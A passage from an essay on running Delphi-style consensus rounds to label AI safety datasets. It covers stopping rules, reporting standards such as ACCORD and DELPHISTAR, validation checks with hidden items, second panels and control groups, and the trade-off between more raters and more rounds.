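Khodyakov and colleagues define ratings as stable when they do not differ significantly between two successive rounds. They advise against continuing until the panel agrees, because a forced consensus can hide real disagreement. Under their definition, a panel that has considered the reasons and remains split can still be stable. Gattrell and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for agreement that reaches the threshold in at least two rounds, so a panel that splits six to four in every round never becomes stable.

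A significance test can't establish that a single item is stable when the panel is small. If all three raters on a panel move in the same direction, a two-sided sign test still gives a p-value of 0.25, so every item would count as stable. Even when all raters move the same way, it takes at least six of them to bring the p-value below 0.05. Organisers with small panels can instead set a limit for the whole batch, such as stopping when fewer than 5% of the ratings changed in the last round. The 5% threshold is a judgement, and organisers should choose it in advance.

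Organisers should count changes in individual ratings as well as changes in labels. If one rater switches from "safe" to "unsafe" and another switches the other way, the vote count and the label stay the same even though two people have changed their minds. Raters can also move towards the median without changing it, so a stable median doesn't rule out a great deal of conformity.

Khodyakov and colleagues prefer to fix the number of rounds beforehand. A project can combine this with a stability rule by stopping after the second round if the ratings are stable and after the third regardless, which makes its budget predictable. If an item still divides the panel, the dataset keeps the full distribution of its ratings and marks it as disputed.

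### What to publish

Dataset users need both the first and the final ratings to judge the effect of feedback. The two main reporting standards cover much of what else should be reported. ACCORD, a 35-item checklist by Gattrell and colleagues, covers how consensus was defined, whether items that reached consensus returned for another vote, what feedback was given, and anything changed or removed during the study. It covers the final results but not the first-round ratings. DELPHISTAR, by Niederberger and colleagues, has 38 items, 20 of them about method.

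*Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends the DELPHISTAR reporting guideline for the health and social sciences and mentions ACCORD as an alternative for biomedicine. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* cautions that both are too new for anyone to know how widely researchers will adopt them. Neither guideline covers AI datasets, and ACCORD excludes fields outside health, but most of what they require applies equally well to labels. Both also rest on judgement, since panels voted on what authors should report.

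Organisers of a safety dataset who overrule a panel's label should publish the original label, the votes and their reasons. After three rounds, ACCORD's item on patients and the public had 76% support, which was below the threshold. The project's steering committee restored it by a unanimous vote of 11, arguing that patients' involvement is essential in some studies. The committee reported the votes and its reasons, so readers can judge the decision for themselves.

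Publishing each person's ratings could expose raters who judged sensitive material. Code names help, and Hemming and colleagues let experts choose their own. But a rare specialty or distinctive writing style can still identify a rater, so organisers need raters' consent before collecting any data.

### Three checks

Even a careful procedure can produce bad labels. Three checks can each reveal different problems, provided the organisers decide beforehand which results would count against the labels.

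Hidden items with known answers test whether feedback makes labels more accurate, which provides the kind of outside criterion that Sackman found missing from most Delphi studies. The organisers mix in items whose correct label follows clearly from the policy or from settled facts, and choose hard ones so that raters will often disagree. Then they count how many labels the second round corrected and how many it made wrong. If the second round changed 15 labels and corrected 12 of them, luck would be an unlikely explanation (a two-sided p-value of about 0.04). If it corrected only 9 of the 15, there would be little reason to believe that it helped. If it made more labels wrong than it corrected, the dataset should use the first-round labels.

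Hidden items with known answers can also show which raters deserve more weight. Khodyakov and colleagues advise against unequal weights without evidence that they improve the results, and Hemming and colleagues report that past performance on similar questions can identify the most valuable experts. But hidden items can't test judgements about values, and raters may do better on them than on items whose answers nobody can establish.

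A second panel tests reliability. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend running at least two panels at the same time, with randomly assigned members and the same procedure. For a dataset, the second panel can complete the whole procedure on a random sample of items. The organisers compare the two panels' labels before and after feedback. The worst result would be for agreement to rise within each panel but stay flat or fall between them, because this would mean that each panel had settled on its own answer. Khodyakov and colleagues suggest keeping the items on which both panels agree, but doing this would remove the hardest cases from a dataset.

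The sample size limits what this check can show. If two panels give the same label to 85% of 200 items, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The first panel would have disputed only about 40 of those items, and if the two panels matched on 60% of them, the margin for that group would be about 15 points. If borderline cases matter most to a project, its sample should include more of them.

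A control group that re-rates items without feedback shows how much the ratings would have changed anyway. In the earlier example, three raters each made random mistakes on 7% of items and split on about 200 out of 1,000. If they rated those 200 again with new random mistakes, they would split on only about 40. Four fifths of the disputes would disappear without anyone learning anything, and an organiser with no control group would credit the feedback. Real raters remember their answers and have lasting differences, so re-rating alone would probably resolve fewer disputes than this.

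The organisers can use the same raters for the control by randomly choosing half of the disputed items as control items. Raters first reconsider these items without new information and see the reasons only afterwards, much as in Dalkey's control groups. If the control labels change as much as the other labels, and in the same direction, the feedback has added nothing and the project can drop it. If labels converge much more on the items with feedback, but accuracy on the hidden items doesn't improve, conformity is the more likely explanation for the convergence.

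### More raters or more rounds?

Money for a second round could also pay for more independent first ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what these would achieve. Suppose a share R of the variation in one person's ratings reflects real differences between items, and the remaining 1 − R is random error. Averaging k independent ratings leaves the real differences unchanged and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

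R / (R + (1 − R)/k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the formula that linked one psychiatrist's reliability to that of three. Starting from 0.27, the single-psychiatrist figure for how well an answer encouraged users to act, it gives:

| Independent raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.88 |

Reaching 0.8 takes about 11 raters, and each extra rater adds less than the one before. This fits the advice of Hemming and colleagues, who cite evidence that groups gain only a little from growing beyond 6 to 12 members.

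The formula fails when raters differ systematically, because it treats all differences between them as random errors that cancel out. If strict raters score every answer two points higher for harm than lenient ones, and different people rate different items, an answer's score will depend partly on who rated it. If the raters belong to two camps, one scoring an answer 2 and the other 8, a large panel drawn equally from both will reliably average about 5, a score that neither camp thinks is right. A large panel recruited mostly from one camp will produce a different score just as reliably.

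The formula also counts an error that all raters share as a real feature of the item, and feedback makes it more misleading. Suppose the members of a large panel each start with a reliability of 0.27 and then move halfway towards the panel's mean. Their individual errors shrink to a quarter of the original variance, and the apparent reliability of one rater rises to about 0.60. Under the formula, 3 raters would then appear to be enough to reach 0.8, instead of 11, even though the raters have learnt nothing. Organisers should therefore use only first-round ratings in this calculation.

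Money is better spent on more raters when disagreements look like random differences in severity, such as scores of 4, 5 and 6 with no substantive argument behind them. It is better spent on a second round when one rater has pointed to something the others can check. In that case extra votes can even do harm, as in the earlier example of a hidden danger. Neither more raters nor a second round will resolve a real conflict of values. Organisers therefore need brief reasons from raters on disputed items before deciding how to spend the money.

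### A budget for 1,000 items

For a dataset of 1,000 items with three raters each, the first round takes 3,000 ratings. If the raters disagree on 20% of the items, a second round on those 200 takes 600 more. The organisers might also add 100 hidden items, half of which turn out to be disputed, and have a second panel work through 200 items, a fifth of which are disputed.

| Work | Items | Ratings |
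|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Second round on disputed items | 200 | 600 |
| **Total without checks** | | **3,600** |
| Hidden items, first round | 100 | 300 |
| Hidden items, second round | 50 | 150 |
| Second panel, first round | 200 | 600 |
| Second panel, second round | 40 | 120 |
| Control ratings without feedback | 100 | 300 |
| Sample of agreed items, re-rated | 50 | 150 |
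| **Total with checks** | | **5,220** |

The checks add 1,620 ratings, or 45%. The total is still lower than the 6,000 ratings needed to send every item through two rounds without checks, and less than half of the 11,000 needed for 11 raters to label every item.

Instead of collecting the 600 second-round ratings, a project could have three more independent raters rate each disputed item. If the formula's assumptions held and the reliability of one rater on those items were 0.27, reliability would rise from 0.53 to 0.69. The benefit of a second round is harder to predict because it depends on whether the better-informed raters persuade the others. Second ratings may also take longer, since raters have to read and weigh the reasons. If each takes three times as long as a first rating, the same time would cover 1,800 first ratings, or nine more raters for every disputed item.

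The checks add proportionally less work as a dataset grows, because the precision of each depends mainly on the size of its own sample. For 10,000 items with the same rate of disputes, the two rounds would take 36,000 ratings, and the same 1,620 check ratings would add only 4.5%. A small project that can't run all the checks could start with the hidden items, which take 450 ratings here and are the only check that directly measures accuracy.
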